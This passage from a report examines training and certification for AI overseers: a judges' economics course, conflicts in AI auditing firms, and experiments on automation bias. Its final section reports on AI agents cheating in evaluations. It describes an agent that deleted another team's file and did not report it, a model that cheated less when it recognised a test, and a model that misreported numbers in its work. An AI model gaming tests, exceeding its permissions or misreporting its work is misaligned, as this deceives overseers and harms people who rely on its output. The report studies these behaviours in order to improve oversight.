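| Conservative circuit votes in other cases, first six years | Up 6 points | Quite possibly |
| Prison sentences for non-drug crimes | Up 8 points | Unlikely |
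| Prison sentences for drug crimes | Up 5 points | Quite possibly |

Across all crimes, the share of convicted defendants whom judges sent to prison rose by 6 percentage points after the course. Sentences also became about 20% longer, though Ash and colleagues are less sure of this estimate.

These are changes in behaviour, the third of Kirkpatrick's four levels, and they are large for a course of two or three weeks. The result on regulators is the most relevant to AI, but it has some weaknesses. The attending judges' votes on these agencies were already shifting, compared with their colleagues', in the three years before the course. This earlier shift disappears in several alternative calculations, but the researchers can't fully rule out that judges applied because their views were already changing. The result on regulators also disappears if courts and years with more cases are given more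 weight. The appendix puts the average share of votes against these agencies at 87%, which leaves little room for a rise of 16 points. Perhaps the attending judges started from a much lower share, or the table reverses the votes.

Ash and colleagues also suggest that the course could explain 10% of the rise in conservative rulings between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply the five-point effect over all years by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives two points of the 20-point rise. This estimate is very uncertain because the margin of error around the five-point effect includes zero. By the same arithmetic, the course could explain anywhere from none of the rise to more than a third of it.

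### Did the judges simply learn sound economics?

A defender of the course could accept all these results and argue that the donors paid for a public service that improved judges' rulings. On this view, many judges had never considered what a regulation costs until they took the course, and considering it led them to find more often that an agency had gone too far.

Several findings support this. Ash and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Baye and Wright in which losing parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with economics training. Judges' votes hardly changed in non-economic cases, such as those about civil rights and free speech, where they would be expected to shift if the course had simply made judges more conservative. Sentencing changed least for drug crimes, and Friedman usually began his lectures with the case for legalising drugs. The judges seem to have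 followed particular arguments rather than become more conservative in general.

Robert Carter, a district judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought all the economists at the course had "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy, so he seems unlikely to have been duped. He still said the course had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

Other findings are harder to explain as the result of judges learning sound economics. Judges used no more statistical language after the course, and possibly less, although statistics was on the syllabus. Later judges didn't cite their opinions more often, though one might expect them to if the opinions had improved. The harsher sentences are the hardest to explain, especially as the course said little about crime. An economist can argue for long sentences because criminals weigh the punishment against the chance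 of getting caught, so a harsher punishment can make up for a low chance of arrest. But an economist can equally argue that prison is expensive for taxpayers, hurts prisoners' families and stops people from working. Ash and colleagues couldn't predict beforehand which argument would prevail.

The choice of topics may explain this better than any error in the teaching. George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne "did not provide for too much balance". According to Priest, the liberal economists got topics far from the subjects in dispute. Samuelson usually spoke about personal investments, and Orley Ashenfelter showed how the weather predicts the price of wine. Judges could therefore hear eminent economists from both sides but only one side's views on regulation.

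A lecture by Armen Alchian shows how this could work. Alchian asked the judges to imagine that crushing a capsule would clean all the air in Los Angeles. He said he wouldn't crush it, because cleaner air would raise rents, and poor Black residents who were used to the smog would have to pay $20 a month more. The reasoning is valid as far as it goes, since rents do rise where the air is better. But another economist could have taken an equally standard approach and begun with the factories, which pay nothing for the illness their smoke causes. The syllabus did cover such costs, as externalities, but a judge deciding an appeal from the Environmental Protection Agency would probably remember the capsule.

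A course can therefore teach sound economics and still favour its donors. Ash and colleagues conclude that nothing in the course was outside mainstream economics, that its effects were conservative, and that a course based on more recent research would be quite different. To separate the two explanations, researchers could sort the agencies' rules by whether their benefits exceeded their costs. Judges who had learned to weigh costs and benefits should have supported the worthwhile rules more often and the wasteful ones less often. If they supported both kinds less often, learning to weigh costs and benefits would not explain the change.

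Part of the effect may also have come from the judges' contacts, which may have mattered more than the lectures. The center continued to send them reading material and invite them to events. Judges who attended were more likely to hire law clerks from George Mason University, where the center had moved, and the Republican appointees among them were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' network.

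The binge eating modules left out the drug's worst dangers, which a pharmacist could have caught by reading the label. A similar check on Manne's course would have found almost nothing wrong. Ash and colleagues argue that this helped the sponsors, because sceptical judges would have seen through crude propaganda but could be persuaded by respected academics with reputations to protect. An AI developer that wanted to influence auditors would likewise do better to send its most honest safety researchers than its sales staff. Even if everything the researchers said about the risks they work on were true, the auditors would still come away with the company's idea of which risks matter.

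### Who writes the AI auditors' exam

AI auditors, unlike integrators, can already qualify without a developer's help. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. According to the exam guide, candidates have two and a half hours to answer 90 multiple-choice questions, supervised at a test centre or by video. AI operations make up 46% of the exam, governance and risk 33%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%.

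ISACA has no AI model to sell, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It also requires more of candidates than Anthropic does. Candidates must already hold an auditing or accounting qualification, according to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, and must follow a code of ethics. ISACA can revoke the credential of anyone who breaks the code.

But ISACA earns money from every candidate. The exam costs $459 for members and $599 for others, and ISACA also sells a review course, a manual, a workshop and a bank of more than 200 practice questions. An exam that hardly anyone passed would soon lose customers, and so would one with a reputation for being worthless. The risk of a bad reputation probably protects the standard fairly well as long as employers can tell a good AI auditor from a bad one, but few currently can.

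Auditors also can't learn what is wrong with a particular product by studying for a general exam. If the triage assistant underrates the urgency of elderly patients without chest pain, an ISACA-certified auditor should know how to sample past cases, including those where nurse and software agreed. They would still need to learn from the developer, the integrator or the hospital's own records that age and missing symptoms were worth testing. An independently qualified auditor can ask the developer for this information without having to accept its view of what a good audit is.

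Most organisations that want a certificate for themselves, rather than for their staff, use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. It covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for finding and correcting errors, but not that its triage assistant makes few of them.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that issue these certificates. ISO's final draft (2025) has sections on impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditors' competence, and rules on how long an audit should take. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, says that specific competence criteria are needed because this certification market is new. Without them, a firm that had long certified factories' quality procedures could have started certifying hospitals' AI with the same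 staff. ISO adds that others can build the standard into schemes for certifying AI products, which would bring it closer to what patients care about.

ISO/IEC 42006 supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard with strict independence rules for all certifiers of management systems. A certification body may not sell advice on the kind of management system it certifies. If a related firm has advised a client, the usual remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying that client. But general courses don't count as advice, so a certification body may teach a hospital's managers how AI management systems work and then certify the hospital, provided that it didn't tell them how to set up their own.

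The EU's AI Act is stricter still about notified bodies, the outside assessors that governments approve to check certain products before sale. Article 31 requires them to be independent of the provider and of any other company with an economic interest in the system they assess, and bars them from consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. But for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including triage, the Act lets the provider assess its own system. The triage assistant would normally need an outside assessor only if it also counted as a medical device.

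### Consultancies that both install and audit AI

Deloitte, KPMG and PwC began as accounting firms, and auditing other companies' accounts is still a large part of their business. They are now also integrators for Anthropic and have together promised 60,000 Claude certifications. At least two of the three also sell AI assurance, in which an outside firm examines a client's AI system or its controls and gives a formal opinion that others can rely on.

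| Firm | Claude certifications promised | Other work with Anthropic | AI assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 15,000 | A centre of Claude specialists; Claude for 470,000 staff | In preparation in June 2025 |
| KPMG | 15,000 | Joint Claude products for companies that private equity firms own | On sale |
| PwC | 30,000 | A joint centre of expertise | On sale since June 2025 |

The evidence on Deloitte's AI assurance work is the thinnest. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC told the Financial Times they were preparing to launch AI assurance. Deloitte's plans for installing AI are much clearer. In Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network*, Deloitte and Anthropic promised specialists to help clients move from trials to large-scale use.

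PwC has gone furthest in both assuring AI and deploying it. PwC (2025) launched its US assurance service, promising an independent view of the "integrity, robustness and fairness" of clients' AI. Less than a year later, PwC (2026) announced that it would use Claude to rebuild clients' business functions in every industry it serves. PwC's Canadian firm also sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001, according to Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026).

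A KPMG sales sheet lists AI assurance next to help with designing a client's AI governance, which is one of the things an assurance team would examine. In CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, Rob Fisher, KPMG's head of advisory, recommends an "integrated" approach to AI readiness and assurance. In May 2026, KPMG announced that it was putting Claude into the software platform it uses to serve clients.

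None of this proves that the same people do both jobs. PwC UK (2025) calls its assurance service "distinct from" its advice on AI risks and controls, and says its assurance teams combine auditors with people who have deep technical knowledge of AI. A client would want to know whether those technical people also install Claude.

The firms do have to follow rules on independence. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* says that its AI reports follow the standards of the American accountants' professional body, and PwC UK follows those of an international board. Both require the firm to be independent of the client whose system it examines. A consultancy that had designed the hospital's AI controls would be judging its own work if it then gave a formal opinion on them. The rules for financial audits of listed American companies are stricter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from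 designing these clients' financial information systems.

These rules deal mainly with the firm's ties to its client, whereas the new ties are to the client's supplier. In a hypothetical case, one consultancy installs the triage assistant, which runs on Claude, and the hospital hires another to audit it. The auditing firm appears independent because it has never worked for the hospital, but it has thousands of staff with Claude certificates, it sells Claude projects to other hospitals, and its rank with Anthropic depends partly on how many customers it has. If its auditors find that the underlying model is unreliable with elderly patients, their report will be awkward for colleagues who are selling the same model to another hospital.

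No AI audit by these firms is known to have gone wrong because of this overlap, but such audits are so new that there is little record to examine. The overlap is a conflict of interest to manage, not evidence of bad work, and it can also make audits better. An engineer who has installed 30 Claude systems knows where they tend to break, while an auditor who has only read about them might approve a system that the engineer would immediately doubt. Separating the two roles completely would deprive audits of that experience.

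The firms could reduce the conflict without much expense. They could tell each assurance client which developers they have partnerships with and how much they earn from each one. They could leave assurance staff out of the count of certified employees they report to Anthropic, so that auditors don't count towards a sales rank. Engineers who install Claude could suggest what to test, while people who don't work on Claude projects run the tests and write the opinion.

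KPMG (2026) announced in August that its AI agent aIQ Capture had earned a certificate called AIUC-1 after more than 900 technical tests by outsiders. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which issues the certificate, also sells audits and insurance for AI agents. Outside testing is better than KPMG certifying itself, and an insurer that has to pay for failures has a good reason to test strictly.

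The same announcement credits experts from Anthropic with founding the AIUC-1 standard. KPMG is joining the group of companies that helps shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" with KPMG. That relationship may be proper, since few people yet know how to test AI agents and they are bound to keep dealing with one another. But if KPMG starts auditing clients against AIUC-1, it will be a certificate holder, an adviser on the standard and an auditor at the same time.

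### Training for civil servants and regulators

Governments have also begun to accept training from AI developers, usually along with the product. In July 2025 the British government announced that Google Cloud would help train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital skills and AI by 2030. A month later the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, arranged for each agency to get ChatGPT for $1 for a year. OpenAI offered government staff introductory training through its Academy. Anthropic then offered Claude at the same price to all three branches of the US government, including the federal courts.

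Most of this training teaches people to use the products. An official who learns to summarise 400 public comments with a chatbot gains a useful skill, and probably also learns that chatbots make mistakes. The training has the same commercial effect as OpenAI's courses for the public. When the year of $1 pricing ends and the agency has to pay full price, its staff will know one product well and hardly know the others.

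Training regulators raises harder problems, though the courses may look alike. A regulator may have to decide whether a developer's safety report is good enough, whether to investigate an accident or whether to delay a product, and knowing how to write a good prompt helps little with these decisions.

The argument for letting developers teach regulators is that regulators would otherwise know too little to oversee AI systems. An official who doesn't know how developers test a model can't tell a thorough safety report from one that only looks thorough, and may ban something harmless or approve something dangerous. As with integrators, the developers know their models best and can update a course faster than a university.

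Some evidence suggests that teaching can improve officials' decisions. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Azgad-Tromer and Talley in which utility regulators set prices more in line with standard financial theory after taking a finance course. They also cite an experiment in Brazil in which randomly chosen mayors learned about research on which policies work. The mayors changed their views and then changed their policies. In both cases, ignorance had been part of the problem, and fairly modest teaching helped.

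But these studies also show how easily a course can change what officials do, which is a concern if the teacher has an interest in their decisions. The federal judges were better protected from influence than most regulators are, since they held their jobs for life and heard lawyers for both sides in every case. Their rulings still changed after two or three weeks of lectures. A junior official at an AI regulator may spend most of the week talking to companies, hear from injured people only after something has gone wrong, and hope to work for a developer later.

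Regulators need the developers' knowledge, but they can get much of it without taking the developers' courses. They can require test results, question the engineers who produced them and run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, employs researchers who test models from several developers, often before release. It relies on the developers for early access, so it isn't fully independent. But its staff can compare different companies' models and teach other officials what they found.

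A government that still wants a developer's course for its regulators should look closely at who teaches which session. Manne could truthfully say that he had invited economists of different views, but one of the liberals spoke to the judges about wine. A regulator's course could similarly have an outside critic give an evening lecture on the history of AI while the developer's staff teach the sessions on testing, accidents and when to intervene. It would be better for the developer's engineers to explain how the model works and hand over their list of known failures, and for someone with no commercial interest to teach officials how to look for failures that aren't on the list.

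## Experiments on training people to catch AI errors

Training for overseers works if they afterwards catch more of the system's errors without rejecting many more of its correct answers. Psychologists studied such training with automated control systems long before chatbots existed, and researchers have recently begun to test it with language models.

### How many errors get past an overseer

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. A triage nurse makes a commission error by following wrong advice, for example by leaving a pale, sweating 80-year-old at level 4 because the assistant proposed it. A nurse makes an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no warning, for example by missing a dangerous drop in blood pressure that the software should have flagged.

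Suppose the hospital sees 50,000 emergency patients a year and the assistant ranks 2% of them, or 1,000 people, too low. The number of uncaught errors is the number the assistant makes multiplied by the share the nurses miss.

| Situation | Patients ranked too low | Share nurses catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 40% | 600 |
| After training | 1,000 | 60% | 400 |
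| After training, with a better version of the assistant | 500 | 60% | 200 |
| The same, but the nurses have stopped looking closely | 500 | 20% | 400 |

The case in the last row could happen in practice. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI model rarely errs, and then miss the few errors it does make.

Training can also make nurses too suspicious of the assistant. If the assistant ranks the other 49,000 patients correctly and the course leads nurses to wrongly change an extra 1% of those rankings, the course adds 490 mistakes while preventing 200. Many of the new mistakes would be less serious, since moving a patient up the queue unnecessarily only delays others.

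Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The correct suggestions presumably helped, so these gaps overstate how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy compared with working alone.

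### Doctors who had already studied AI

Doctors can still follow bad advice from a chatbot after 20 hours of training on AI. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed the training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

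Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages seem to cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with them.

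The trial shows that doctors still make errors after training, but not whether training reduces those errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the researchers could measure only the effect of bad advice. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, or just as badly. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give them all the same flawed suggestions. The type of training could matter too, because 20 hours on those topics could be almost all lectures or include a lot of practice at finding mistakes.

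### Practising on failures or hearing about them

In 2008, psychologists in Berlin compared two ways of training people to catch an automated aid's errors. Participants watched over a simulated life support system and stepped in when something broke, helped by an aid that diagnosed the fault. During training, some practised with an aid that occasionally gave a wrong diagnosis. The psychologists only told the others that this could happen. Those who had practised on wrong diagnoses checked the aid more carefully afterwards, but not carefully enough to remove the risk.

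A companion experiment with 24 people shows that the benefit can be narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the rest that failures might occur. The first group then relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors as the others. Similarly, a nurse who has practised noticing when the assistant fails to flag low blood pressure may still accept a wrong urgency level from it.

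Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who worked on the Berlin experiments, reviewed this field in 2010. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. These conclusions are compatible with the Berlin results, because training can reduce a bias without preventing it. Simple practice with a machine that nearly always works is also very different from practice on selected failures, and may teach people to stop checking.

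Warnings can also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports three experiments in which people classified items with an AI model's help. In the first two, people who were warned made fewer mistakes than people who weren't, whether the warning gave the model's error rate (first experiment) or said only that the AI might make errors (second). In the third, a general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's systematic error when they later worked alone.

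A specific warning may work better than a vague one. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), which models how people learn to check AI output, suggests that if people treat a general warning as an error rate they only loosely believe, its effect will be small and will fade as they see the AI being right. This is a prediction rather than an experimental finding, but a seller could easily act on it by telling nurses what share of heart attacks without chest pain the assistant ranks too low.

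### What people learned from a coding agent's mistakes

The most detailed recent evidence on learning from failures comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two it had an error that the checks missed. The researchers had told everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

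Despite this warning, participants fixed only 27.8% of the hidden errors in the first three tasks. After the researchers showed them how their solutions had actually performed, they fixed 51.4% in the next three.

This is a large improvement for a few minutes of feedback, but every participant saw the results of the first round before starting the second, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the software and the type of task. It is less likely that the second-round tasks were easier, because the researchers varied which set of three came first. A fair test would show results to half the participants and give the other half a break without them.

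The benefit of seeing a failure may also wear off quickly. When a task with a hidden error came straight after one with a visible failure, participants fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with no error came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people did the tasks in the second order, so the true difference may be much smaller. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the visible failure came before or after the hidden error.

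Other research gives some reason to expect the effects of overseer training to fade. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching people about AI through its failures, much as some training exposes people to weakened forms of misinformation. It cites a finding that the effects of that misinformation training weaken after about 13 days without a refresher. If overseer training fades at anything like that rate, a yearly renewal such as Anthropic's is far too infrequent. The evidence for the proposal itself comes from informal observations of students. The paper says a proper test would randomly assign people to this method, ordinary teaching or no teaching, and check their behaviour after a delay.

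Participants in the coding experiment were poor judges of their own work. When they missed a hidden error and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Seeing their first results hardly changed this. A hospital therefore can't find out whether nurses are ready by asking them.

Knowing the subject seems to have helped more than knowing the tool. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between success and experience with AI agents. These results fit the mammogram experiment, in which the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. An hour of training on unusual heart attacks could help the triage nurse more than an hour on writing prompts.

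Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be the time it took to fix the code, but careful checking also takes time. A hospital that trains its nurses and then gives them 30 seconds per patient will therefore waste much of the training.

Another approach is to teach people a model's weak points directly, but so far it has not fully succeeded. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They found that the model they studied had failure patterns worth teaching, but that researchers need better automated methods of finding them. This supports the case for involving developers, who have more failures to search than anyone else. Stringham and colleagues also proposed judging such teaching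 by whether people can use the patterns to predict when the model is likely to be wrong. For example, a nurse who learned that the assistant underrates some elderly patients, and then moved every elderly patient up the queue, would know the pattern but be unable to predict which patients the assistant was likely to underrate.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model for a science task, compared with pupils who hadn't attended. The study measured pupils' behaviour instead of relying on self-reports, but it shows only a short-term effect, which may not carry over to high-pressure workplaces such as emergency departments.

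### A course that shows the product failing

The evidence for practising on failures is promising but limited. The clearest comparisons are small and predate language models, and the coding experiment had no control group. But if this kind of practice works best, the best course for overseers would repeatedly show them the product failing.

Showing trainees the system's errors is awkward for a seller. At a trade fair, the maker of the triage assistant would demonstrate it on patients it ranks correctly, but a good trainer would choose the pale 80-year-old, then a dozen more patients it gets wrong. A hospital still deciding whether to buy might see that lesson. The seller could instead offer a pleasant course that describes the same risks in words, and nurses would probably rate it higher.

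A useful exercise wouldn't be hard to build. Nurses could work through 60 past cases at normal speed. The assistant's level would be wrong in 12 of them, but the nurses wouldn't know which ones or how many. After each case, they would learn what had happened to the patient. A few weeks later, a test on new cases would count both the errors they missed and the correct suggestions they overruled. The exercise would need several kinds of error, because practice with missed alarms didn't help the Berlin participants catch wrong diagnoses.

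Telling nurses the right answer is essential because, as *Verification Learning Theory* points out, people who practise without correct feedback can't learn whether their judgement was right. Ordinary shifts rarely provide that feedback, since a triage nurse may never hear what happened to a patient sent to the waiting room. The same problem limits OpenAI's lessons inside ChatGPT. Learners may come across real mistakes there, but they will learn from a mistake only if they recognise it or somebody points it out.

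Researchers have built software that plants errors for teaching. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a tool with which children design their own chatbots. If a child's instructions were poor, the tool rewrote the chatbot's answers to sound fluent but be wrong. The children couldn't turn this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it. A developer could offer hospitals a practice version of the triage assistant that works the same way, as long as it never touched a real patient's record. *Are You Sure?* (2026) recommends simulated attacks for teaching users about security, partly because users who noticed one said they would be more careful. This is weaker evidence than observing that they were more careful.

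Overseers may also need to practise overseeing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks. This catches errors but saves no time, so it wouldn't be possible for someone like a nurse with people waiting. Some participants suggested concentrating on tests where they expected the AI to do worst, such as those with unusual answers or with zero or full marks. This is sensible if their expectations are right, and the developer's list of known failures would help them check.

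A seller could reasonably object that an exercise with 20% wrong answers will make nurses distrust a product that is wrong only 2% of the time. The hospital could keep the wrong answers in the exercise and reduce this risk by telling nurses the real error rate and counting needless corrections in the test. Before accepting any seller's course, a hospital could ask how many wrong outputs each nurse will see and what share nurses usually catch before and after the training.

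### Why the lessons date quickly

Knowing how one model fails may be nearly useless for overseeing another. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat, for example by fooling the program that scores their work or by crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

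Gray Swan tested 20 models repeatedly in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The table gives six of the results, from the tracker and Faisal's report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | About one run in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | 5 |
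| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 1.6 |

Someone who learned to oversee agents with Gemini 3.8 Flash would expect to find cheating in most runs like these. If they then checked 100 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, they would have a 45% chance of finding no cheating, at the measured rate. They might conclude that checking was pointless, which is the mistake the nurses made in the last row of the worked example. Practice on planted failures therefore matters more with a reliable model, because ordinary work supplies too few real ones.

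These rates come from a chosen set of scenarios, so a deployer's own rate could be quite different. The margins of error are also wide enough that small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate on these tests could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. None of this could easily explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

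The developer's name is a poor guide to how a model ranks, since Google's models appear both near the top of the table and at the bottom. The ranking also changes with the type of failure. Google's newest models were among the strongest when Gray Swan tested resistance to hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, which Anthropic's course for engineers also covers. A course that taught overseers which models to trust would have to do so separately for each type of failure.

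New releases can overturn such lessons within days. In November 2026 a researcher who writes as peralice reported that models often kept cheating on a test even when it was obvious that they were being tested. Four days later, peralice (2026) reported different behaviour from a new model in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In the one scenario tested, adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

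The new model's cheating was also harder to spot. At first peralice thought the grading software had wrongly flagged some honest runs, but closer inspection showed that the model had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code. An overseer who had practised only on crude cheating, such as deleted tests, could easily have approved that work.

General lessons need replacing much less often than examples of a particular model's errors. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations, so overseers will need to know about it whichever model they use. A triage nurse who has learned to look at the patient before reading the assistant's suggestion can keep doing so after an update. To keep the examples current, the consultancy could run each new version on the same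 past patients before the update, remove the errors it no longer makes from the exercise and add any new ones.
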